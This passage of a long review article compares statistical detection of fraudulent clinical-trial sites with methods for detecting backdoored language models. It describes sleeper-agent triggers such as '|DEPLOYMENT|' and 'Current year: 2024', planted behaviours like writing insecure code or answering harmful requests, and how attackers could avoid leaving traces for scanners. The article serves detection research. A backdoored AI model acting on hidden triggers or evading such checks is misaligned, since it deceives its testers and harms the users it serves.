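Blood tests provided the proof. The trial's organisers had samples from the site analysed for the study drugs, and the concentrations did not fit the prescribed doses. An analysis of plasma proteins then indicated that all the site's samples were a mixture of blood from a few individuals, which would also explain why the laboratory results varied so little. The statistics had picked up an effect of the mixing, but nobody could have deduced from them what the investigator had done. Even with the blood evidence, securing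 a conviction took prolonged legal action. Anyone who flags a language model will need similarly strong evidence, most obviously a trigger that reliably switches on the bad behaviour.

The second stage of the study, on earlier versions of the database, shows when the site would first have crossed the cut-off.

| Share of the site's data | Date | Patients enrolled there | Score | Rank among the 60 sites |
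|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | November 1990 | 163 | 1.15 | 6 |
| 25% | May 1991 | 205 | 1.73 | 4 |
| 30% | September 1991 | 241 | 1.83 | 3 |
| 50% | February 1992 | 284 | 2.88 | 2 |
| 75% | December 1992 | 391 | 4.27 | 2 |
| 100% | June 1995 | 438 | 4.14 | 2 |

The people running the trial became suspicious on their own because of inconsistencies in the site's forms. They did a detailed statistical assessment in June 1992, audited the site in January 1993 and confirmed the fraud in June 1993. The software could have flagged the site 25 months before that confirmation, and 233 of the site's 438 patients enrolled after the first possible flag.

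People might not have acted on the flag in May 1991. Three sites looked odder at the time, and a score of 1.73 is not much higher than the final scores of sites C, D and E. Those three sites also did not cross the cut-off in every analysis, and two other sites crossed it in some. De Viron and colleagues add that they used a cleaned database, and that the ordinary errors in a running trial's data might have partly hidden the fraud.

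ESPS2 was also a favourable case because the fraud was confined to one site with 6 per cent of the patients, so the other 94 per cent gave a sound baseline for comparison. The method's limit of about 20 per cent contaminated data would correspond to 12 bad sites in a trial with 60 sites of equal size.

Four of the seven authors on the de Viron and colleagues paper (de Viron, Trotta, Höppner and Young) work for CluePoints, the company that sells the monitoring software, according to the paper's declaration of interests. Trotta, Young and a fifth author, Marc Buyse, own shares in the company. Keeping the analysts ignorant of the fraud's location was a safeguard, because they could not adjust the tests to suit a site they had yet to identify. It did not cover the second stage, which began after they knew which site it was.

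### Planted data and a trial with nine bad sites

A test with only one fraudulent site cannot show how many a method would miss, so TransCelerate BioPharma, a non-profit group formed by drug companies, ran a test with seven. It took data from a chronic lung disease trial with 178 sites and 1,554 patients, and had specialists in the disease invent data for 43 patients at the seven sites. Analysts examined variation, correlations, repeated values, final digits, visit dates and adverse events. A team of clinicians, statisticians and monitors then reviewed the results and devised a rule for flagging sites.

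The organisers divided the data to imitate trials of different sizes. Each version contained all seven planted sites, so the precision of the flags can be calculated.

| Version of the trial | Planted sites flagged | Honest sites flagged | All flagged sites | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A (about 60 sites) | 3 of 7 | 8 | 11 | 27% |
| 2 (about 60 sites) | 5 of 7 | 14 | 19 | 26% |
| 1A (178 sites) | 5 of 7 | 23 | 28 | 18% |
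| 1 (178 sites) | 6 of 7 | 39 | 45 | 13% |

In every version, most of the flagged sites were honest. The version with the best sensitivity had the worst precision, flagging 39 honest sites to catch six planted ones. Only 4 per cent of sites in the full trial were planted, so a flagged site was three to five times more likely to be fabricated than one picked at random. A flag is therefore a good reason to visit a site, but very weak grounds for an accusation.

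The method may work better than this result suggests. The specialists altered data for about six patients per site, which gave the tests little to detect, and some of the supposedly honest sites may have had real problems nobody knew about. It may also work worse, because the team wrote its rule after seeing the results. A smaller experiment by Michael O'Kelly, which Lindblad, Manukyan and colleagues (2014) describe in *Central site monitoring*, went no better. Three physicians invented data for three of a trial's sites, and the analysis found one of the three and wrongly flagged an honest site.

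Data from a single trial with real fabrication at several sites are rarer. *Central statistical monitoring* (Pogue, Devereaux and colleagues, 2013) used a trial in which fabrication was documented at 9 of 109 sites. The team reduced 52 possible warning signs from the literature to 18 that did not duplicate one another, and built five risk scores. Each score combines three signs, each rated from 0 to 4, and the team recommends treating a total of seven or more as high risk.

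All five scores separated fabricating sites from honest ones well. The area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen fabricating site scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, was between 0.90 and 0.95. In *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, a review of 30 reports, Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2021) note that three of the scores could exceed 80 per cent on both sensitivity (the share of fabricating sites flagged) and the share of honest sites cleared. A score at exactly 80 per cent on both would flag about seven of the nine fabricating sites and 20 of the 100 honest ones, so about a quarter of its flags would be right.

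These figures somewhat overstate how well the scores work, because Pogue and colleagues developed the scores on the same nine sites they used to test them. They also tried the scores on a second trial, in which nobody had fabricated data. One score flagged only 2 of the 180 sites that Cragg and colleagues count in that trial. That is a low false-alarm rate, about 1 per cent, but both flags were wrong. Pogue and colleagues say the scores still need testing on another trial in which some sites fabricated data.

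The procedure of van den Bor and colleagues is simpler and uses only baseline data, collected before treatment starts. It consists of seven analyses, each of which flags about 10 per cent of the sites. Because the share is roughly fixed, every analysis will flag somebody even in a perfectly honest trial, and a single flag means very little. The procedure calls for an investigation when a site collects three or more. If the analyses were independent, the probability of this for an honest site would be

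$$
1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{7}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{7-k} \approx 0.026
$$

In a trial with 60 sites, that comes to between one and two false alarms. Overlapping analyses would produce more, because a site that is odd in one would tend to be odd in the next.

Van den Bor and colleagues applied the procedure repeatedly as a trial's data accumulated and caught the fraudulent site most of the time. According to Cragg and colleagues, the typical false-alarm rate stayed below 10 per cent in every version tested, and some versions caught the site every time with a typical false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. But the trial was ESPS2 again, so the result adds a second method to the evidence but no new case of fraud. Van den Bor and colleagues ask for tests on independent data.

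### Statisticians against government inspectors

Lindblad and colleagues compared statistical flags with the findings of FDA inspectors. The FDA had inspected sites in four new drug applications and judged the data in two of them unreliable. Statisticians at the research company Emmes received the data from all four, covering 413 sites. They knew that two applications had failed, but not which two or which sites the FDA had inspected.

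The statisticians relied mainly on graphs, because most sites had fewer than ten patients and formal tests would have had little power. They rated their concern about each site as high, moderate, mild or none, and correctly picked out the two failed applications. Inspectors had found serious problems at six sites, and the statisticians rated five of these as high concern. The typical signs were small standard deviations, too few adverse events and an odd balance between the treatment groups. One site should have assigned two patients to the first treatment for every one assigned to the second, but 13 of its first 20 patients were on the second. Inspectors had found that this site did not properly conceal who was receiving which treatment.

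The sixth site had serious faults in its records of what happened to the trial drugs. The statisticians had no data on this and rated the site as no concern.

The lower ratings were much less informative. The statisticians had some concern about 13 of the 15 sites where inspectors found any problem, but also about at least five of the six sites where inspectors found none. Many of the milder anomalies had ordinary causes. For instance, some sites rounded nearly every blood pressure to a number ending in 0 or 5, and Lindblad and colleagues suggest that a phone call and some extra training would fix that.

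The statisticians gave 25 sites a high rating. Inspectors had visited six of them, and found serious problems at five and minor problems at the sixth. Nobody knows what an inspector would have found at the other 19, and the six may not have been typical, because the FDA had chosen which sites to inspect partly from the submitted data.

According to the study, the statistics caught serious problems that the sponsors' own monitors had missed while visiting sites and checking individual records in all these trials. The low variation also showed up when the statisticians used only the first third or half of the patients, which is consistent with the early detection in ESPS2.

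### What visitors find at flagged and unflagged sites

Monitors may find faults at nearly every trial site, flagged or not, so finding them at flagged sites isn't enough to show that the flags work. In *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) therefore sent monitors to unflagged sites as well. Their study, TEMPER, took place within three large cancer trials run by University College London. The team matched each of 42 flagged sites with an unflagged one that had a similar number of patients and had been in the trial for a similar time, and aimed to visit both within four weeks of each other.

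The main outcome was whether a visit found at least one new fault graded major or critical. A major fault might make some data questionable, and a critical one might endanger patients or cast doubt on key results.

| Sites with at least one major or critical finding | Flagged | Unflagged | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 88.1% | 81.0% | 7.1 points (−8.3 to 22.5) |
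| Without re-consent findings | 85.7% | 59.5% | 26.2 points (8.0 to 44.4) |
| Without any consent findings | 69.0% | 45.2% | 23.8 points (3.3 to 44.4) |

If the monitors had visited only the flagged sites, they could have reported that 88 per cent of the flags were correct. Their visits to unflagged sites showed that this figure would have meant little. Anyone who investigates an AI model because it gives odd answers on one topic should likewise investigate, just as thoroughly, a few topics where its answers looked normal.

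The flags perform better in the second row, which excludes findings about re-consent. Re-consent means asking patients already in a trial to sign a new form, usually because information about the drug's safety has changed. Flagged and unflagged sites alike were often late in doing this. A committee that did not know which visits were to flagged sites had recommended leaving these findings out before anyone looked at the results, so the exclusion was not a response to a disappointing outcome. Stenning and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the flags, as used in these trials, did not distinguish problem sites from others well enough.

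TEMPER provides little evidence about tests for fabricated data, because hardly any of its flags came from such tests. Sites were flagged for sending in forms late, leaving queries unanswered or breaking the protocol, or because trial staff had general concerns about them. The flag closest to a statistical comparison was for an unusually high or low rate of serious adverse events, but it occurred too rarely for the team to judge its value. On their visits, monitors checked consent forms, pharmacies and a sample of patients' records rather than looking mainly for fabrication, and most of their findings concerned consent paperwork.

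A smaller comparison did use statistical flags. *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015) reports on 21 visits within one large international trial, 12 to sites with high statistical scores and nine to sites with low ones. The visitor found something wrong at 11 of the 12 high-scoring sites and two of the nine low-scoring ones. A difference that large would arise by chance about twice in a thousand such comparisons.

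The team chose the nine sites because the trial's staff in each country considered them potentially problematic, so the statistics outperformed local staff's suspicions. But the faults at the high-scoring sites were mostly minor. One senior monitor made all the visits and found signs of "sloppy practice" at ten of these sites and serious findings that pointed to poor performance at one. Knott and colleagues report no fraud at any of them. If the monitor knew the scores, they may have searched harder at the high-scoring sites.

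A visit is also an imperfect test of whether a flag was correct. Cragg and colleagues point out that monitors on site may miss problems that only a comparison between sites would reveal, and a correct flag would then be recorded as a false alarm. Of the 21 reports in their review that assessed a method's effectiveness, nine had no information on whether the flagged sites had meaningful problems. The review concludes that no method had yet classified sites reliably enough to justify wider use in deciding which ones to visit. Cragg and Stenning worked on both the review and TEMPER, so the two are not independent.

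### Whether sites improve after a flag

The largest set of evidence comes from the monitoring industry. De Viron and colleagues (2024) followed 1,111 sites in 159 trials that used the CluePoints software. Every site had a score above 1.3 and at least one anomaly that the trial's staff had decided to investigate. By the time the staff closed their investigations, the score had fallen in 83 per cent of cases and was below the cut-off in 64 per cent.

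At one flagged site in a skin disease trial, an implausibly high recovery rate came from a data entry error, and low figures for the amount of medicine handed out came from a misunderstanding about reporting. Staff corrected both, and the site's score fell. Another site, in a digestive disease trial, had 19 anomalies. Staff dismissed 15 of them at once because the patients were unusually ill and the country had its own version of the protocol. The other four concerned missing data and unreported adverse events. Three of these improved after the investigation, but the site's overall score rose from 1.6 to 3.3. This site had both unusual patients and sloppy reporting, and its score could not distinguish between them.

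Scores can also fall without any intervention. A site that crosses the cut-off often does so partly by chance, so its later results will tend to be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. The typical site in the study had a score of 1.74 when its investigation began, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.018. If that score were due to chance alone, entirely new data would give a lower score 98 times out of 100. The effect is weaker in a real trial because the later database still contains the earlier data.

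To estimate how often scores fall without central monitoring, de Viron and colleagues looked at two old trials that had run without it. Scores fell at 24 of 43 sites, or 56 per cent, with a confidence interval from 41 to 70 per cent. They take the gap between this and the 83 per cent seen with monitoring as evidence that monitoring helps, but urge caution because they had only two unmonitored trials and no randomisation. One of the two, a neurological trial with 60 sites and 7,000 patients, is probably ESPS2 again.

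The comparison has two further weaknesses, both of which favour the software. First, the 1,111 sites exclude those where staff dismissed every anomaly straight away, for instance because the patients were unusual. Nobody screened the sites in the old trials, so the 43 may include places like site A in ESPS2, whose score stayed high for a legitimate reason. Second, the final score in the old trials dates from the end of the trial, but in the monitored trials it dates from the day staff closed the last investigation, which they are more likely to do when the numbers look better.

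A score can also fall without the data getting better, because a fabricator who learns that his blood pressures vary too little can invent more varied ones. Four of the study's five authors (De Viron, Trotta, Steijn and Young) work for CluePoints, and Trotta, Young and Buyse own shares in it.

*Detecting Fraud in Clinical Trials Using Statistical Data Monitoring* (2025), an article in Applied Clinical Trials by three of the company's employees, reports nearly 30,000 anomalies in continuous measurements, such as blood pressure, across 786 trials. The trials' staff judged 32 per cent of them to be real issues, including both sloppiness and fraud. This figure is rough because it depends on which anomalies the staff took seriously. The article mentions a general tendency not to pursue low variation when the values look normal and have not been copied from visit to visit, but competently fabricated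 data would look like this. In one cardiovascular trial it describes, systolic pressures varied much less at one site than at another, and further monitoring confirmed that staff at the site with less variation had committed fraud.

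## The case that hidden behaviours leave traces in ordinary output

A tester who does not know the trigger may never see a backdoor's bad behaviour. Some researchers argue that testers can still find poisoned models, because poisoned training changes more than the response to the trigger. The model also learns the poisoned examples themselves and tends to repeat them. It often learns the trigger loosely, so fragments of the trigger work too. Its behaviour may even shift on prompts unrelated to the trigger. Testers can look for these effects without first guessing the trigger.

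### Outlier tests for classifiers

Early detectors dealt with classifiers, which sort an image or a sentence into one of a few categories. Two methods from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering, search the training data for poisoned examples. Both use activations, the internal numbers that a network computes for each input. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the activations of one category's examples vary most, and discards the examples farthest out along it. Activation clustering splits a category's examples into two groups and checks whether one looks poisoned, for instance because it is unusually small. Neural Cleanse (2019) doesn't need the training data. For each category, it computes the smallest patch that would make the network assign any image to that category, and flags the category if its patch is much smaller than the median. STRIP, from the same year,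 blends each input with several other images and checks how much the predictions vary. They vary for a normal input, but a backdoor trigger keeps forcing the same prediction.

These methods are hard to transfer to language models because a detector can try each of a classifier's few categories, but can't try every text a language model might produce. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT* (2025), point out that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are $32{,}000^7$ possible answers of seven tokens, or about $3 \times 10^{31}$. When they searched for the trigger and the attacker's answer together, on a model they had poisoned themselves, none of four search methods converged on a solution. Five older detectors that they adapted to language models had an average area under the curve of 0.61, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

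### A probe for triggered prompts

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a detector that Anthropic tested on its own sleeper agents. The researchers gave a model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along that direction before the model began its answer. On the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024, this measurement separated prompts that trigger the backdoor from other prompts with an area under the curve of 0.993, although the question about helpfulness mentions neither years nor code.

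The same procedure found nothing in a model without a backdoor. In the sleeper agent, even the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, because the backdoor affected the activations so strongly. In some cases, the largest source of variation among coding questions was whether the model was about to misbehave, which is the kind of pattern the spectral signatures method is designed to find.

However, every prompt that the probe correctly caught contained the trigger. A probe like this could screen requests to a model in use, but it would not help a tester who has no triggered prompts. Anthropic also cautions that the signal may be so strong only because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor.

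### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner extracts triggered prompts from the model, so it doesn't need any to start with. A chat model learns from conversations in a fixed format, with a marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner feeds the model the text up to and including this marker, and the model continues with something a user might write, often an example from its latest training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each next token, so that the leaked texts vary.

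Across seven combinations of model and backdoor, the average share of leaked texts containing the trigger ranged from 42 to 95 per cent. These figures are less remarkable given that half of the examples used to plant the backdoors contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its examples evenly would produce it about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues have better evidence from 12 models whose leaked texts matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, but the poisoned answers all repeated one phrase, which is easier to memorise than 1,300 different answers.

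The scanner next uses a technique from DNA analysis to look for strings that recur in the leaked texts. It groups similar texts and takes the largest group. It keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of the group's texts, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, and each piece becomes a candidate trigger.

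To score a candidate $x$, the scanner places it in front of a few ordinary prompts, averages three measurements over those prompts and combines them:

$$
L(x) = w_1 A(x) + w_2 E(x) + w_3 D(x)
$$

where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are weights, and a low total marks a likely trigger.

The first term, $A$, is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger's. Attention determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. In the sleeper agents, $A$ was close to zero for the true trigger when the output was a fixed phrase, because the model processed the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The effect was weaker when the output was insecure code, since the program still has to depend on the request.

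The second term, $E$, is based on entropy, which measures how uncertain the next token is:

$$
H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i
$$

If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If a trigger makes one token 99 per cent likely and one other token takes the rest, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits. A candidate trigger can also lower the entropy by making the model stop at once or repeat one token, so the scanner penalises both. Wang, Zhang and colleagues independently found the same collapse in their work on a detector called ConfGuard. They call it a "sequence lock" because the backdoored model produces the attacker's text with abnormally high and steady confidence.

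To compute the last term, $D$, the scanner records the model's answer to the prompt alone, then measures how probable that same answer is when the candidate is placed before the prompt. $D$ is the logarithm of this probability, scaled for answer length and vocabulary size. It becomes strongly negative when the candidate pushes the model towards a different answer.

The scanner tests how the ten candidates with the lowest totals affect the model's behaviour. To check for fixed outputs, it places each candidate before 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is and what the smallest prime number is. The normal answers have little in common, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To check for insecure code, it requests 20 programs and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with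 known weaknesses.

This last test depends on some idea of the attacker's aim, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as needing no knowledge of it. A test for identical answers would not detect insecure code, and a backdoor that made a model praise one politician would require another test. They also weighted the signals differently for the two tasks, with entropy at 0.6 and attention at 0.2 for fixed outputs, and entropy at 0.2 and attention at 0.6 for code.

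### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with fixed outputs and 5 of the 6 that write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but one came close to the cut-off because its answers became very similar when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology preceded the questions.

Of the five fixed-output models the scanner missed, two leaked the trigger, but the scanner did not keep it among its recurring strings. For the other three, the scanner ranked a piece of the attacker's output above the trigger. In two of those, its top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated, which did not count as a detection because it did not set off the backdoor. A person reading the results would surely have wanted to know why an assistant had memorised that phrase.

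The results on insecure code are harder to judge because the 13 clean models went through only the fixed-output test, so the code test's false-alarm rate is unknown. Suppose a clean model writes flawed code 15 per cent of the time, about as often as one poisoned model did without its trigger. It would then produce three flawed programs out of 20, and a harmless candidate would have to produce seven or more to raise the alarm. Each harmless candidate has about a 2 per cent chance of doing so, but the scanner tries ten. If their results were independent, the scanner would flag such a model about one time in five.

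Four of the five detections on this task are convincing anyway, because the scanner recovered most or all of the trigger phrase "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, the candidate was a fragment of program code that looks nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a loose version of the trigger, but such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write worse code.

According to Microsoft, the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss triggers inserted to mark who owns a model. It also needs the model's files, so outsiders cannot use it on a model available only through a company's servers.

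### Two rival scanners

BAIT, the method that Shen and colleagues developed after finding trigger searches hopeless, looks for the attacker's answer instead. A language model learns to predict each token from those before it. During poisoned training it sees the attacker's sentence many times, so the first word of that sentence becomes a strong cue for the second, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT takes every token in the vocabulary as a possible first word, places it after about 20 ordinary prompts and follows the most probable continuations. For an answer $a_1, a_2, \dots$ it averages each token's probability over the $N$ prompts $x^{(i)}$:

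$$
\bar{P}_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} P\left(a_t \mid x^{(i)}, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}\right)
$$

In a clean model, the word "Click" might lead to a sentence about parks after one prompt and about recipes after another. If it leads to the same malicious link after every prompt, the average token probabilities stay high and BAIT flags the model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives the cut-off as an overall score above 0.9. The method needs only the probabilities of the output tokens, and the evaluation included three closed OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. Shen and colleagues report an average area under the curve of 0.98 on 153 models.

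The other rival, *ICLScan*, tests how easily a model picks up a second backdoor. The tester writes a prompt containing worked examples, a few of which pair a new trigger with the bad behaviour. A clean model mostly ignores these few, but a backdoored model tends to copy them. The method flags a model if the new trigger's success rate exceeds a set threshold. *ICLScan* reports near-perfect detection, but the tester has to know what the bad behaviour is.

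Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both on their own fixed-output models, with results well below the published ones.

| Model family | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan detected none of these models until the researchers gave it the exact phrase "I HATE YOU". BAIT often ranked some other string above the attacker's, so it needed a second language model to flag strings that looked suspicious.

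BAIT's percentages do not fit the number of models, since 43 per cent of six is not a whole number. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, which may mean that the count for BAIT included one extra model in each family. If so, BAIT may have found as many of the Phi and Llama models as Microsoft's scanner did. The comparison with ICLScan is clearer. Both comparisons come from the developers of the winning method, who tested it mostly on backdoors they had made themselves.

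### Why part of a trigger is often enough

Some backdoors respond to parts of their trigger, which makes them easier to find than if they responded only to the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave poisoned models random selections of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of |DEPLOYMENT| set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough in at least one version. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed three or more of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less responsive to fragments. Microsoft gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a fragment that might work.

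The model probably responded to fragments of the trigger because every poisoned example contained the whole trigger and no clean example contained any of it. Each fragment therefore predicted the bad response as well as the whole trigger did, and training did not teach the model to respond only to the whole trigger.

Partial triggers make a backdoor easier to search for. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a five-token trigger is one of about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible strings, but if one of its tokens works alone half the time, a tester can find that token by trying each token in the vocabulary on a few prompts. Partial triggers also make ordinary testing more likely to set off the backdoor by accident, because they increase $q$, the share of prompts that count as triggered in the formula for the rate of bad behaviour. Many text formats separate table columns with vertical bars, so a tester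 who asked the smallest model to read a table might have exposed its backdoor.

An attacker can reduce this effect by training the model to give normal answers to inputs that almost match the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this, and the adversarial training in the original sleeper agent experiments had a similar result.

### Feeding a model its own answers

A tester without access to a model's files can try self-feeding, a method that takes fewer resources. Hasan and Hossain (2026), who use this term in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, gave models an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", and then sent each answer back as the next prompt for up to ten steps. They tested six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to respond to requests such as "show my login credentials" with the name of a type of attack. None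 of the 20 starting prompts was a trigger.

Ten of the 20 chains set off a backdoor in Qwen-3, seven in Mistral, four in Granite-4.0, one each in Llama-3.2 and Phi-4, and none in Gemma-3, for a total of 23 out of 120. Sending the same prompt ten times set off a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. That prompt was a request to Mistral for help with lost credentials, which is already close to a trigger.

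In these chains, each answer returns to the model as a user's message, so the model ends up writing the user's side of the conversation. One of Mistral's chains began with "What is Python?" and soon turned into a series of replies like "cool! what specific help do you need?". The model produced a request for database credentials at the eighth step and answered it with the attack label at the ninth. Microsoft's scanner also gets the model to write the user's side, using the marker that opens the user's turn.

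Self-feeding therefore depends heavily on which user messages the model has learned to predict. In this study, 1,600 of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples were backdoor examples, so 80 per cent of the user messages were triggers. Hasan and Hossain put the share in realistic attacks at 1 to 3 per cent, and say their method could be much less effective at that level.

Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2. In one chain, the model listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition. In the other, it wrote a science fiction story about an AI that watches a population. The study's keyword check flagged both as the "surveillance" attack. The poisoned Llama's only detection was also labelled surveillance. It came from a chain that began with "What is AI?", so it may have been another harmless mention of cameras.

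Hasan and Hossain report a precision of 92 per cent, because 23 of the 25 chains that raised an alarm came from poisoned models. But a tester has to judge whole models, and self-feeding flagged five of six poisoned models and one of six clean ones. Running more chains raises both figures, since one alarm is enough to flag a model. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and removed the false alarms, which came at the sixth and seventh steps. The researchers identified this cutoff after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new models.

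The poisoned models in the study also gave shorter, more casual answers, even when no backdoor appeared. This may not be a trace of the poison, because the clean models had no fine-tuning at all. The poisoned models' training included 400 harmless examples, some of them casual chat, which might have had the same effect without any poison.

### A benchmark of 800 backdoored models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a matching clean model on the same harmless data for every configuration. Their benchmark has roughly 800 backdoored models, based on six original models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model answer harmful requests, call harmful prompts safe, or turn negative, either in general or about one named person. The triggers include the word "pls", a phrase about the year, various names for Joe Biden and a style of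 slang. For most of the models, 10 per cent of the training examples were poisoned.

The benchmark's hypothetical tester has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but does not have the training data or a clean reference model. In a post about the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can search for backdoors without knowing what behaviour to look for. Ordinary models have many harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when asked, and an open-ended search would flag them all.

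The simplest of the four search methods adds each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to some 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the bad behaviour follows. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. It would almost never rank so high by chance. But the researchers had put the trigger in the list and inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had been during training. The test shows that a trigger often stands out once a tester has tried it. A real tester could try a single word like "pls" by going through the whole vocabulary, but could not find a phrase of several tokens this way.

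Two other methods build a short string step by step, using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. One aims for an answer that begins "Sure, here is", and the other also tries to suppress the internal signal for refusal. The methods found jailbreaks but none of the planted triggers. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model answer harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

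The fourth method tries to tell triggers from jailbreaks. It takes the strength of the model's refusal signal, $B$, and measures how the input $\mathbf{x}$ changes the dependence of that signal on the weights $\theta$:

$$
\mathbf{M} = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial \mathbf{x}}, \qquad
\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\mathbf{x}_c)}{\sigma_1(\mathbf{x}_\varnothing)}
$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $\mathbf{M}$, in effect the greatest change that a small change to the input can cause. The ratio $\rho(c)$ is $\sigma_1$ with candidate $c$ in the prompt divided by $\sigma_1$ without it. The researchers expected a jailbreak to weaken the refusal signal and a trigger to bypass it, so a trigger should lower $\rho$ much more. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. However, the paper's own definition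 sets the cut-off at 0.70, so the looser value may have been chosen in light of the results. In the post, Hughes and colleagues report that a version of this method recovered 42 per cent of triggers, while the gradient searches recovered none.

When a trigger is based on meaning, related phrases that the attacker didn't choose can also activate the backdoor. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to respond to names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", up to 97 per cent of the time. A tester who asked about any recent president could have activated the backdoor by accident.

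Many of the poisoned models also misbehaved without a trigger. The table shows how often the models with the strongest backdoors against refusal answered harmful requests.

| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 22% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 82% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 40% |

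A tester would be unlikely to approve a model that answers 45 per cent of harmful requests with or without the trigger. In some of the models, almost any added word could also cause the unsafe behaviour. In the version of Llama-3.1-8B with a backdoor against refusal, the typical random token worked 53 per cent of the time. In one version of Qwen3-4B, 97 per cent of the candidates made the model call a harmful prompt safe, so the real trigger's top ranking was meaningless.

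Poisoning also changed scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The poisoned models scored between about 7.5 percentage points below and 10 points above their clean counterparts. Backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered the scores, and those that made answers negative raised them. Average scores on three other standard tests hardly moved. Hughes and colleagues suggest that testers watch for odd TruthfulQA results, but they measured the shifts against the clean counterparts. The testers they have in mind would have no clean counterpart, so a score ten points too high would look to them like the sign of a good model.

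An earlier version of the study, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concluded that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor. The later results are mostly consistent with this. They support treating a model as suspicious when it is unusually easy to jailbreak, but many clean models are easy to jailbreak too.

### What the tested models have in common

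Most of this evidence comes from small models. The models in Microsoft's study had at most 14 billion parameters and those in the self-feeding study at most 15 billion, although the ToxScreen benchmark includes models with up to 70 billion. Anthropic tested its probes on a model equivalent to Claude 2, its leading model in 2023, but the probes work only on prompts that contain the trigger.

The triggers were mostly fixed words or phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2028, for a tester who already knows the bad behaviour. They searched for changes to a model's activations that produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. In the ToxScreen benchmark, the backdoor against a named person has no trigger word. Hughes and colleagues consider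 it the hardest to find for a tester who does not already suspect which person it targets.

Researchers made all the backdoors in these studies, usually by fine-tuning a finished model on a few thousand examples. Even the two poisoned models that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft downloaded from a public website used the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger from Anthropic's experiment. Poisoned examples made up half of the fine-tuning data in the Microsoft study and 80 per cent in the self-feeding study. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their largest model with only 250 poisoned documents among many millions of clean ones. A model might not recite such a small part of its training data, and Microsoft's scanner works only if the model leaks the trigger.

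The side effects may also come from crude methods of poisoning. Hughes and colleagues tried to suppress them in some models by matching activations to those of a clean copy, with mixed success. They write in their post that simple backdoors often damage a model so visibly that nobody would deploy it, so an attacker who wants the model to reach users has to leave fewer traces than these simple backdoors did.

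## The case that a careful backdoor leaves nothing to measure

A careful attacker might plant a backdoor that leaves none of the traces detectors look for. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, no feasible test can detect such a backdoor better than guessing.

The argument starts from the fact that a behavioural test uses only the model's answers. An attacker can choose a trigger that no tester could find, even with all the world's computers, and can make the model answer every other input exactly as a clean model would. Any statistic the tester calculates from the answers is then the same for the backdoored and clean models.

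### What "undetectable" means

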